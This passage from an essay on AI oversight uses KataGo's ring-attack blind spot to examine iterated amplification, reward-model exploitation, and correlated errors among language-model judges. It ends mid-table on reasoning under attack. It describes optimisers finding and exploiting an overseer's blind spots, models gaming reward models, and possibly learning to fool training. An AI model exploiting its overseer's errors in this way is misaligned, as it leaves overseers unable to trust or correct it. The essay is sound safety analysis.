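A solver gets its information from the rules alone. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compares KataGo with a program that finds provably best moves in certain Go endgame puzzles, where safe stones divide the board into separate areas and only a few small ones are still open. The solver identifies the safe stones, works out the exact value of each open area separately, and then compares how much each possible move would gain. If one move gains at least as much as every alternative, it is optimal. If the gains are not comparable, the solver searches the remaining candidates to the end. It can solve puzzles that take more than 60 moves to play out.

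The puzzles come from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a tiny mistake loses the game. Müller had earlier produced versions that separate the open areas more clearly. The team also made easier test positions, by letting the solver play some of the puzzles to the end and by removing parts of one large puzzle. They counted how often a strong KataGo network chose an optimal move, averaged over five runs:

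| Test set | Positions | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search helped, mostly on the hard puzzles. The team then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. Accuracy on the hard puzzles rose steadily with a weak network, though only to about 60%, while accuracy with the strong network rose and then fell. Some puzzles remained unsolved at every search size.

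One of these puzzles has a single winning move. KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, even with more than 200,000 visits, and after 25,600 visits it spent nearly all of its search on a losing move. In another puzzle, it settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimates for the losing moves in that puzzle stayed high, so it did not distinguish winning moves from losing ones. Husna and Müller attribute many of the mistakes to long corridors of territory with similar values, whose relative worth the network has not learned. KataGo often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

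KataGo also played out winning positions against the solver, using 500 visits per move. KataGo won 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions and all of those that started from parts of the large puzzle.

The puzzles show another class of positions where KataGo's training left errors that a longer search doesn't reliably correct. These positions contain no ring attacks, and the errors are much smaller, half a point rather than a hundred stones. Such errors would be hard to expose through self-play, because two copies of KataGo that misjudge the same corridor may both play it wrongly, and the final score doesn't show which move was the mistake. The solver can identify the mistake because its answer doesn't depend on KataGo.

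Exact solvers exist only for small boards and for endgames with this special structure. They can't solve a ring in the middle of a full board with open areas on all sides. So nobody can calculate the answer in most of the positions where KataGo most needs an independent check, and the check has to come from an opponent who tries to prove KataGo wrong.

### Training against a population

In theory, self-play can find such opponents by itself. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A Go program that played this way would have no weakness for an adversary to exploit. But self-play can fail to converge in games like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one alternative and loses to the other. A program that always trains against its latest version may learn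 paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again.

Researchers had reason to think this would not matter much for strong Go programs. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that real games become less like rock-paper-scissors as skill increases, so the better player wins. The ring adversary is a counterexample, since it beats versions of KataGo that beat human professionals but itself loses to most amateurs.

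Both papers on the ring attack propose methods that train against many opponents instead of one. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a collection of strategies. It repeatedly works out how to mix them, trains a new strategy to do well against that mixture, and adds it to the collection. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top human level at the video game *StarCraft II*, trained similarly in a league of different agents. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that PSRO might discover strategies like the ring attack automatically and train them away.

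The papers also mention methods that aim for an equilibrium more directly. Counterfactual regret minimisation repeatedly adjusts a strategy according to how much better each alternative would have done. It has beaten professional poker players, but it is difficult to apply to games as large as Go. DeepNash, a later DeepMind program, approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. The papers also suggest updating the victim while adversaries learn to exploit it, so that the adversaries no longer face a fixed target.

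Wang and colleagues expect population methods to need more computation than self-play. Iterated adversarial training, a simple version of these methods, added one new opponent per round and kept all the earlier ones in the data, but nine opponents were not enough.

Variety alone would not be enough either, because programs trained separately from KataGo also misjudge rings. A population of such programs could play one another for a long time without any of them deliberately capturing a ring. The ring attack came from an adversary trained only to beat KataGo, so a population would probably need members trained the same way, and enough of them to find versions of the attack that nobody has seen yet.

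## What this implies for an overseer built from the model it oversees

KataGo got better at rings only when someone supplied positions or opponents from outside its self-play. In Go this is always possible, because anyone can set up a board and play it out. But iterated amplification, Christiano's generalisation of the AlphaGo Zero loop, is meant for tasks where no rule defines a good answer and no person can judge one directly.

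### A person with many assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person cannot judge the designs well unaided, and learning from how such systems turn out means waiting ten years for each data point. So a person, H, gets help from several copies of the current model, X. H asks one copy to compare the costs, another to find groups of passengers whom each design would serve badly, and another to look for risks. H then weighs the answers and chooses a design. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes H and the copies working together. X learns to give the same verdict directly from the original question.

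Four processes run side by side during training:

1. The person answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies.
3. H′ takes the person's place and, again with X's help, answers many more questions.
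4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

At first X's replies are random, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned those, the person can break slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns the harder ones next. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of the person.

The person and the copies together are the amplifier, and X is the distilled network. The amplifier is also the overseer, since its answers train the next version of X. Christiano and colleagues say a key difference from AlphaZero is that their method has no external objective. AlphaZero's search is directed at winning, which the rules of the game define. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer comes only from how the person splits questions and combines replies.

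### What the method assumes

The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and nobody has to manage conflicts among them, because each copy is trained only to answer the question it receives.

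That assumption is about ability, and Christiano is more tentative about intentions. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he hopes that longer thinking might preserve or even improve a model's intentions, but only for a policy that already "wants" to be aligned. He presents designing an amplifier that does this as a tractable but unsolved research problem. Another of his posts, *Universality and security amplification*, outlines a possible argument for safety. It would show that all sufficiently simple queries are safe, and then that a group behaves corrigibly (it accepts correction) as long as every member does.

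Training adds two more conditions. The sampled questions have to cover the subquestions as well as the questions people care about, and Christiano and colleagues leave this to the system's designer. The learning step must also preserve whatever the amplifier got right. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach.

### What the 2018 experiments could show

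Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, or where an item ends up after up to 64 rounds of the same shuffle. A short hand-written program stood in for the person. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The program had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per problem, while training on the true answers required tens of millions of them.

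This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable without an external reward, but almost none about blind spots. The hand-written program always split the questions correctly, and the simplest questions, such as where one round of the shuffle sends a single item, went to a lookup that returned the correct answer. When replies contradicted each other or did not lead to an answer, the program returned a question mark instead of guessing. So X's mistakes could slow learning, but they had little chance of becoming the standard for later answers.

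### The argument from Go

The ring attack suggests how the loop could fail when those protections are missing:

1. The overseer's judgments come from calls to the model.
2. On some inputs, those calls err together.
3. No outside signal reaches those inputs.
4. Training or deployment leads to those inputs.

If all four statements are true, the overseer approves the error and the next model learns it.

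The first three statements were true, or nearly true, of rings in KataGo's self-play, but the fourth became true only when an adversary searched for rings. All four are open to dispute for iterated amplification.

### The person in the loop

A person chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies, so the overseer's judgments don't come from the model alone. In Go, such a person would be an excellent safeguard because people do not share KataGo's error about rings. An amateur who looked at the board before each move would often overrule the search.

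Several features of the method reduce this protection. The person answers only a sample of the questions, and H′ handles the rest by imitation. If a blind spot affects one question in 10,000 and the person answers 20,000, H′ sees about two examples of how the person deals with it. The person may also see only small parts of a long document and must trust the copies about the rest. Christiano and colleagues say a very sophisticated X might eventually take over the choice of subquestions too. They also designed the method for tasks too large for one person to check, so a closer comparison might be a ring whose danger no human player can see, rather than one whose danger the amateur can see.

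People also have blind spots. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the paper on the ring attack and the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives an example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Training on human feedback produced a system that only appeared to grasp an object, which fooled the people rating it.

Having a person involved makes it less true that all judgment comes from the model, but mainly for errors the person would recognise on seeing them.

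### Searching and splitting

Whether the calls to the model err together depends on the questions the amplifier is built to use. In tree search, the network repeatedly judges who is winning on boards that contain the ring, so it makes the same error each time. A decomposition can break the problem into questions in which the ring never appears as a whole.

Take the invented ring from earlier, with sixteen black stones and six liberties, which the network would count as twelve on Wu's hypothesis. A person could instead ask copies of the network only what is on a given point:

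1. Write stone 1 on a list.
2. Take the next stone on the list and ask what is on each of the four points beside it.
3. If a point holds a black stone that is not on the list, add the stone.
4. If a point is empty and not yet on a second list, add it to that one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the first list has no unchecked stones left.

This takes 16 × 4 = 64 questions for a ring away from the edge of the board. The answers are "black" 32 times, "white" 26 times and "empty" six times. The second list then contains six points, the correct number. The procedure returns to stone 1, but stone 1 is already on the list, so it counts nothing twice.

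The difference can decide a game, because a group with six liberties normally loses a race against a group with eight, while a group with twelve would win it. More search over moves would still produce valuations based on twelve liberties, unless the search happened to reach the capture.

One of the toy problems from 2018 has the same structure. X has to sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0, where each star can be 0 or 1. The program replaces the first star with 0, then with 1, uses X to compute the sum for each case, and adds the two sums. The two cases share no inputs, so each of the eight inputs counts once.

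Some ways of splitting the question fail, though. Suppose the person asked at each stone how many liberties lie further along the group, and the copy answering passed the question on to the next stone. Each step is simple, but this is the same rule that Wu suspects the network has learned. It gives the right answer on a straight line of stones, but on a ring it goes round forever or, if someone stops it after a fixed number of steps, counts liberties twice. The method would fail even if every copy did its own step correctly, and someone who chose it after seeing only lines and branches would have no reason to doubt it.

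Even a good decomposition does not determine what X learns. Christiano and colleagues point out that X is not given the decomposition and may reach the answer in a completely different way, including by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this flexibility important because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. But if threatened rings are as rare among the questions as they are in KataGo's games, X could easily learn the faulty running total again.

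The next round would still have an advantage over KataGo. The amplifier would ask about single points again, get six again, and give X the correct target, whereas KataGo's search used the network's own valuation of the ring and mostly returned it as the target. With a good decomposition, asking more questions about rings should be enough to correct X, without anyone having to find an opponent who captures them. This is the best reason to doubt that the Go result carries over to iterated amplification. It applies to questions that split into parts the model reliably gets right, as liberty counting does. The safety of a group also depends on whether it can break out or capture something, which already takes some search to determine, and judging a transit system is much less like counting.

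Splitting also makes the answer depend on many calls being correct. If each of the 64 replies about the ring has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 64 are right only 53% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to about 98%. But the majority helps only if the copies make their mistakes on different calls. On a question that each copy gets wrong 90% of the time, three copies reach a wrong majority 97% of the time.

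The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked until 2024, draws a similar conclusion in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. It argues that the pieces must be not only simple but also unable to "conspire" towards a bad outcome, and that one way to make this precise is to require them to be independent. A single neuron, for example, behaves simply given its inputs, but its behaviour correlates with that of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs.

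Christiano hoped that thinking longer might amplify a model while preserving its good intentions, and it has since become a standard feature of language models. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more computation per answer, without any training against attacks. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as computation increased, though with "important exceptions". KataGo's results were similarly mixed, since a little search defeated the passing trick but millions of visits didn't defeat the ring attack. The average success rate across attacks can therefore be low even when one attack keeps working.

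### Signals from outside

No game result corrects an answer about transit policy. But a commenter under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* asked whether iterated amplification is still grounded, because the person at the bottom of the chain answers without the model's help. Another replied that this is true of the training data. So there is an outside signal, made up of the person's unaided answers and any facts the system can look up. This signal can correct the blind spot in the liberty count, because the procedure ends in facts about single points. It is a much weaker check if the chain ends in the person's hunches about what passengers will want.

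People can also supply the signal later, by checking what the trained model does. Commenters on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* discussed at length how well this can work in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. One commenter argued that the reward model only has to be accurate about the outputs the main model currently produces. If the main model drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates, people will rate them badly, and those ratings will correct the reward model. A lack of robustness would then just mean that the method needs more ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

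Gleave agreed that the repeated corrections might eventually produce an accurate reward model, but he thought the number of ratings could be enormous if each flaw needs its own correction. He also expected the main model to find flaws faster than people could respond, particularly once it had to learn skills that no human demonstrates.

The Go experiments support Gleave on the first point. Over nine rounds of training against ring attacks, the network learned to stop each version and then lost to the next one. The experiments provide little evidence about speed, because the defence used far less compute than the attacks. The commenter's argument also requires people to recognise a bad output, which brings back the problem that iterated amplification was supposed to solve.

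### Stumbling on a blind spot and searching for one

Ordinary self-play seldom put a large ring in danger, but the adversary was rewarded for finding KataGo's mistakes, so it ended up building one in nearly every game.

Training against an overseer can produce the same pressure without any adversary. Suppose the overseer gives sound answers at most 0.95, but one candidate answer in a thousand falls into a blind spot and gets 0.99. If training keeps the best-rated of n candidates, it keeps a flawed one with probability

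1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each candidate independently has a 0.1% chance of falling in a blind spot, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for a hundred candidates, 63% for a thousand and almost 100% for ten thousand. The optimiser keeps whichever candidate scores best, so it can select one that the overseer overrates without being designed to look for blind spots.

Gleave's essay applies this thinking to the main proposals for aligning AI. It distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. The danger then depends on how able the main system is to exploit a helper's errors, and on how much its training rewards it for doing so. The ratings are the essay's own subjective judgments:

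| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

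Iterated amplification does fairly well here because X only imitates the amplifier's answers, so it gains nothing from an answer that the amplifier would overrate but not give. The helper also has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions that would trip them up. But it is very able to exploit itself because it is well placed to know its own weaknesses, and one bad reply could corrupt the rest of the tree of questions.

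The incentive is low only when X learns by imitation, as it did in the 2018 experiments. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplifier and training X to maximise it. That version belongs with the high-risk methods at the top of the table, since X would gain reward from every answer that the overseer overrates.

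Even an unsophisticated optimiser may be able to find such answers. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, adversaries starting from random parameters won decisively against the original KataGo with 0.3% of its training time, and against a hardened version with 6%. Those adversaries trained against a fixed opponent, though, while an overseer can keep learning as the main system changes.

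### Average strength and rare failures

In Go, amplification clearly works on average, and some writers find this encouraging. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) treats a Go program as aligned to the extent that it is trying to win, however badly it plays. If the network overrates some bad positions, the search steers towards them, which is a small misalignment. But the search also examines the positions that follow and corrects the network's values. Retraining loses some of this improvement because the network only approximates the search. AlphaGo Zero became very strong, so the search must gain more than the retraining loses.

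This holds on average but not necessarily for rare cases. Suppose a network misjudges 10% of ordinary positions and every position with a ring, and rings appear in 0.1% of positions. If a round of training halves the ordinary errors but the network still misjudges every ring, the overall error rate falls from 10.1% to 5.1%. The program will win many more games, and its results won't show that it still misjudges rings. Robustness can even decline as play improves, as it did against the ring attack in the transformer experiment described earlier.

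AlexMennen states a better condition for iterated amplification, which is that distillation must not cause alignment problems that the next amplification fails to correct. KataGo failed that condition in its treatment of rings while getting stronger for years.

How much a shared blind spot matters depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. An overseer with a blind spot like the one for rings might be acceptable for grading summaries but not for approving an irreversible action. For high-stakes settings, the paper proposes generating examples that make the model fail and training on them. Gleave's essay cites this work as evidence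 that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of such training.

Testing on random inputs is unlikely to find failures this rare. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will reveal nothing 99% of the time. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* studies ways to estimate such probabilities without having to observe a failure. These methods need a property of the output that a computer can check. In the cases that matter here, a computer can't check whether the overseer's verdict is wrong, because a program that could do so would be a better overseer.

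### Wrong beliefs and wrong aims

KataGo loses rings of stones because it misevaluates them, and nothing suggests that it has any goal except winning. Christiano, however, mainly hopes that amplification will keep a model's intentions good. A defender of iterated amplification could therefore accept all the evidence from Go and still say that a well-meaning model stays well-meaning when it thinks longer, even if it is sometimes mistaken.

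Gleave accepts that most known failures of this kind look like incompetence, and counts them as a reason to expect very powerful AI to arrive later. But he worries about what an incompetent overseer does to the system it trains. If a well-meaning overseer mistakenly gives high marks to some kind of bad behaviour, the main system learns that behaviour and may become very good at it. The overseer's factual mistake then becomes part of what the main system aims for.

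In the discussion under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the same commenter doubted that this would be dangerous. The commenter expected that a model that games its reward model would just do worse work, and that companies would fix the problem early because it costs them money. Gleave replied that rewarding undesirable behaviour even for a while could train a part of the model that works against people's interests. He was unsure whether further training, once someone noticed, would remove that part or only make it better at fooling the training process.

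The Go experiments can't settle this disagreement, because the adversary that builds rings has exactly the aim its designers gave it and KataGo's aim stays the same throughout. They do establish the first step, that a simple optimiser can find and exploit an overseer's unintentional mistakes. The commenter's reassurance is most convincing when the damage is visible, as when an exploited summariser produces gibberish and somebody complains. But KataGo's forecast of winning stayed above 99% for most of the games it was losing, so a company that looked only at that forecast would have seen no problem to fix.

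### Working with an overseer that can fail

Gleave directly compares tree search to iterated amplification. Tree search "helped KataGo but ultimately did not save it", and although other amplifiers may be more sophisticated, they will have to work on problems with more options and longer time horizons than Go. He gives a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they solve it afterwards, when more money and automated research would be available, and 35% that they never do. Solving it, in this sense, only requires that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These figures are one researcher's guesses from early 2023.

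*Exploitable by Default*, a later Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Gleave, opens with the similarly pessimistic view that researchers can perhaps just about make attacks on a Go program very hard, but that this is "not much consolation" for anyone who has to secure a general-purpose system.

The essay therefore presents methods that still work when a helper has blind spots as more promising. It suggests limiting how hard the main system optimises against the overseer, for instance by keeping it close to a model that imitates people. In the invented example above, choosing among ten candidates instead of ten thousand would keep the chance of picking a flawed answer at about 1%, but the improvement would be smaller.

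A second suggestion is for developers to return the main system to an earlier saved version from time to time and retrain it with the current, corrected overseer. Each trick could then be tolerated once, as long as the overseer learned from it. Any difference in behavior between the retrained system and the one it replaced would point to something the old overseer had wrongly rewarded. This addresses the fear that a bad habit might persist after correction, but it requires a good deal of extra training and still depends on somebody noticing the trick.

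Gleave also recommends using several independent helpers of different kinds, so that one can flag another's failure. He warns that a simple vote among models is unreliable because attacks often transfer between them. The Go programs show how different the helpers need to be. Leela Zero would have confirmed KataGo's misjudgment of a ring, but the 64 questions about single points would have exposed the miscount.

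## Whether language models share errors with the models that check them

Language models now grade, filter and correct the answers of other language models, and sometimes their own. The checking model misses an error when it makes the same error itself, as Leela Zero would have missed KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones. Since 2025, several teams have measured how often this happens.

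### Measuring shared errors

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the second model fails on a tenth of the first model's 100 errors, so they share 10. The table compares this pair with one that shares 60:

| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
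| Agreement (both right or both wrong) | 82% | 92% |

The second pair shares 50 more errors than chance would give. If its second model checked the first, it could correct at most 40 of the first model's errors instead of 90. The overall agreement rate shows little of this difference, because two accurate models are both right, and so agree, on most questions.

Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, allows for accuracy:

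k = (o − e) / (1 − e)

- o is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong.
- e is the share that independent models with the same accuracies would reach.

Here e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and o = 0.92, so k = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Two models with 50% accuracy and the same k would agree on 78% of questions, less than the 82% for the independent pair above. When both models are equally accurate, k equals r, the correlation between their errors. This correlation limited how much averaging could help in tree search.

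Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure into CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top answer. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all questions replaces o, and e is the agreement expected from independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose the questions above have ten options, the models are always certain, and they pick the same wrong option on 45 of their 60 shared errors. Then o is 0.905, e is 0.81 + 0.01/9, or about 0.811, and CAPA is about 0.50.

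Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. Among the questions that two models both get wrong, they counted how often the wrong answers coincide. They applied it to two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
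| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second gave the same wrong answer more often than the random rate when both were wrong. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though no public statement connects the two models. This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can be high even for models that rarely fail on the same question.

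Many questions have one tempting wrong option, so even unrelated models make the same errors more often than they would by guessing at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same mistake. The correction helps measure how similar two models are, but it matters less for oversight, because a model that shares an error with the one it checks will miss it whatever the cause.

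### Judges and the models they grade

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges, models that grade other models' answers, favour models that make mistakes like their own. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, once with the answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

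All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since better models deserve better marks and also resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct. It marked only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The study is correlational. Showing that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

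Shared errors probably distort grading because a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found the expected pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, and underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

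Judges may also favour answers because they wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places. But in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues warn that judges are also unreliable on questions they cannot answer, regardless of who wrote the answers. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how much less the judge favoured it. On a test of open-ended helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average 43.5% probability of being better, and 22.9 points of this remained after the correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was 37.6%, and 4.9 points remained. Across 16 models and nine datasets, they attribute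 an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty.

This is good evidence that the judge does not favor its answers mainly because they are its own, but it gives little reassurance about oversight, because the judge still approves a wrong answer either way. The substitute answer may contain the same mistake as the judge's own, and the correction then subtracts the shared error along with the uncertainty.

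### Stronger models, more similar errors

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, and harder questions explained little of the trend. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, an average pair of models from different companies agrees on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. The figure is about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer adds only two points on Helm but almost seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

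Those models are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in leading models from mid-2026. The models judged which of two responses was better on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges. The table below gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges it would take for their average to vary as much as the whole group's. For n judges, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), a rearrangement of the formula for averaging in tree search.

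| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from competing companies, but together they provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A leading model and a small one had a correlation of just 0.07, so mixing the two kinds supplies more independent evidence. However, the mixed group's vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models, because the added independence didn't make up for the small models' weaker judgment.

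Errors in the answer key could account for some of the trend. If two judges err independently on 6% of pairs and the key is wrong on 2%, both judges are marked wrong on most of the pairs where the key is wrong, which produces an apparent error correlation of 0.21. For two judges that each err on a third of pairs, the same key errors produce a correlation of only about 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their small models, as this calculation predicts, but that result is weak evidence about accurate models. The key would have to be wrong on about 5% of pairs to explain the whole correlation of 0.56. That seems high, though nobody has ruled it out for these pairs.

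Language models also share errors when they forecast future events, where no one has written an answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research and a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong at once.

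### Teachers that know different things

Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels and often outperforms it. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. Students improved less on tasks where they were more similar to their teacher (r = −0.85). Most of that correlation reflects the gap in accuracy between teacher and student, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the researchers controlled for the gap.

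On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points from training, which put them above their teachers, who had started 4.1 points ahead. When a teacher was wrong on a question that the student would have got right after training on true answers, the student trained by that teacher still got it right 71.9% of the time. Distillation can therefore remove a teacher's error if the student already has the knowledge needed to correct it, but KataGo's network had no such knowledge about rings.

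Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe this filtering exactly for a simplified case with squared errors and a linear student. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can reproduce, which it inherits in full, and a part that it cannot, which it loses. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. When the student can represent the true answer perfectly, its error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the size of the part it loses.

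In this model, a teacher with the same form as its student offers no gain, because the student can reproduce all of its errors. An amplifier can still do better if it produces answers that a single call to the model would not. Li and Cai also show that comparing teachers never reveals an error they all share, since adding the same error to every teacher leaves their differences unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires some correct answers, even with unlimited unlabelled data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) similarly ties the student's expected gain to its misfit with the teacher, under less restrictive assumptions about the student.

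### More attempts and a vote

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of more search is to sample many answers to the same question and take the most common one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that this method raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 points in a 2023 study, though the gain shrinks as models improve.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a limit on the gains from majority voting. As the number of attempts grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a single attempt is more likely wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the error rate approaches zero even when errors are correlated. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time on 95% of them, but only 30% of the time on the rest. A single attempt is right 58.5% of the time overall, while the accuracy of a large vote approaches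 95%. But on the remaining 5% of questions, voting lowers accuracy from 30% towards zero.

Several studies from 2026 reached this limit after very few attempts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. For the median model, 30 samples were worth only 1.08 independent ones. The samples varied almost independently around the model's average for each question, but that average was wrong, so more samples only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong value. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how individual people would vote, and for more than 99% of them it gave the same prediction in all five runs. Using five runs instead of one did not improve results for the worst-represented group. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different strategies to different attempts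 at competition maths problems, but this did not overcome the limit either.

A different search procedure sometimes helps. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied models that plan which software tools to use and in what order. When a vote among plans from Qwen3.5-9B selected a wrong plan, an independent run selected the same plan in 24 of 25 cases, and a tree search over reasoning steps did so in 14 of 15 comparable cases. With GPT-4o-mini, the vote and the tree search selected the same wrong plan in only 5 of 22 cases. In these cases, the candidates already included a correct plan that the vote did not select.

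On a test of Colombian law described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An external check that could recognise correct answers would recover most of the 14 points lost by majority voting. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since nobody knows which model is best without an answer key.

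### Longer reasoning under attack

Extra computation can also go into longer reasoning, which often defeated attacks in the OpenAI study by Zaremba and colleagues. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on open models, varying the limit on their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments). The two studies agree on where it helps:

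| Task | Models | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, with the attack in text the model must ignore | o1-preview, o1-mini | attacks' success fell towards zero |
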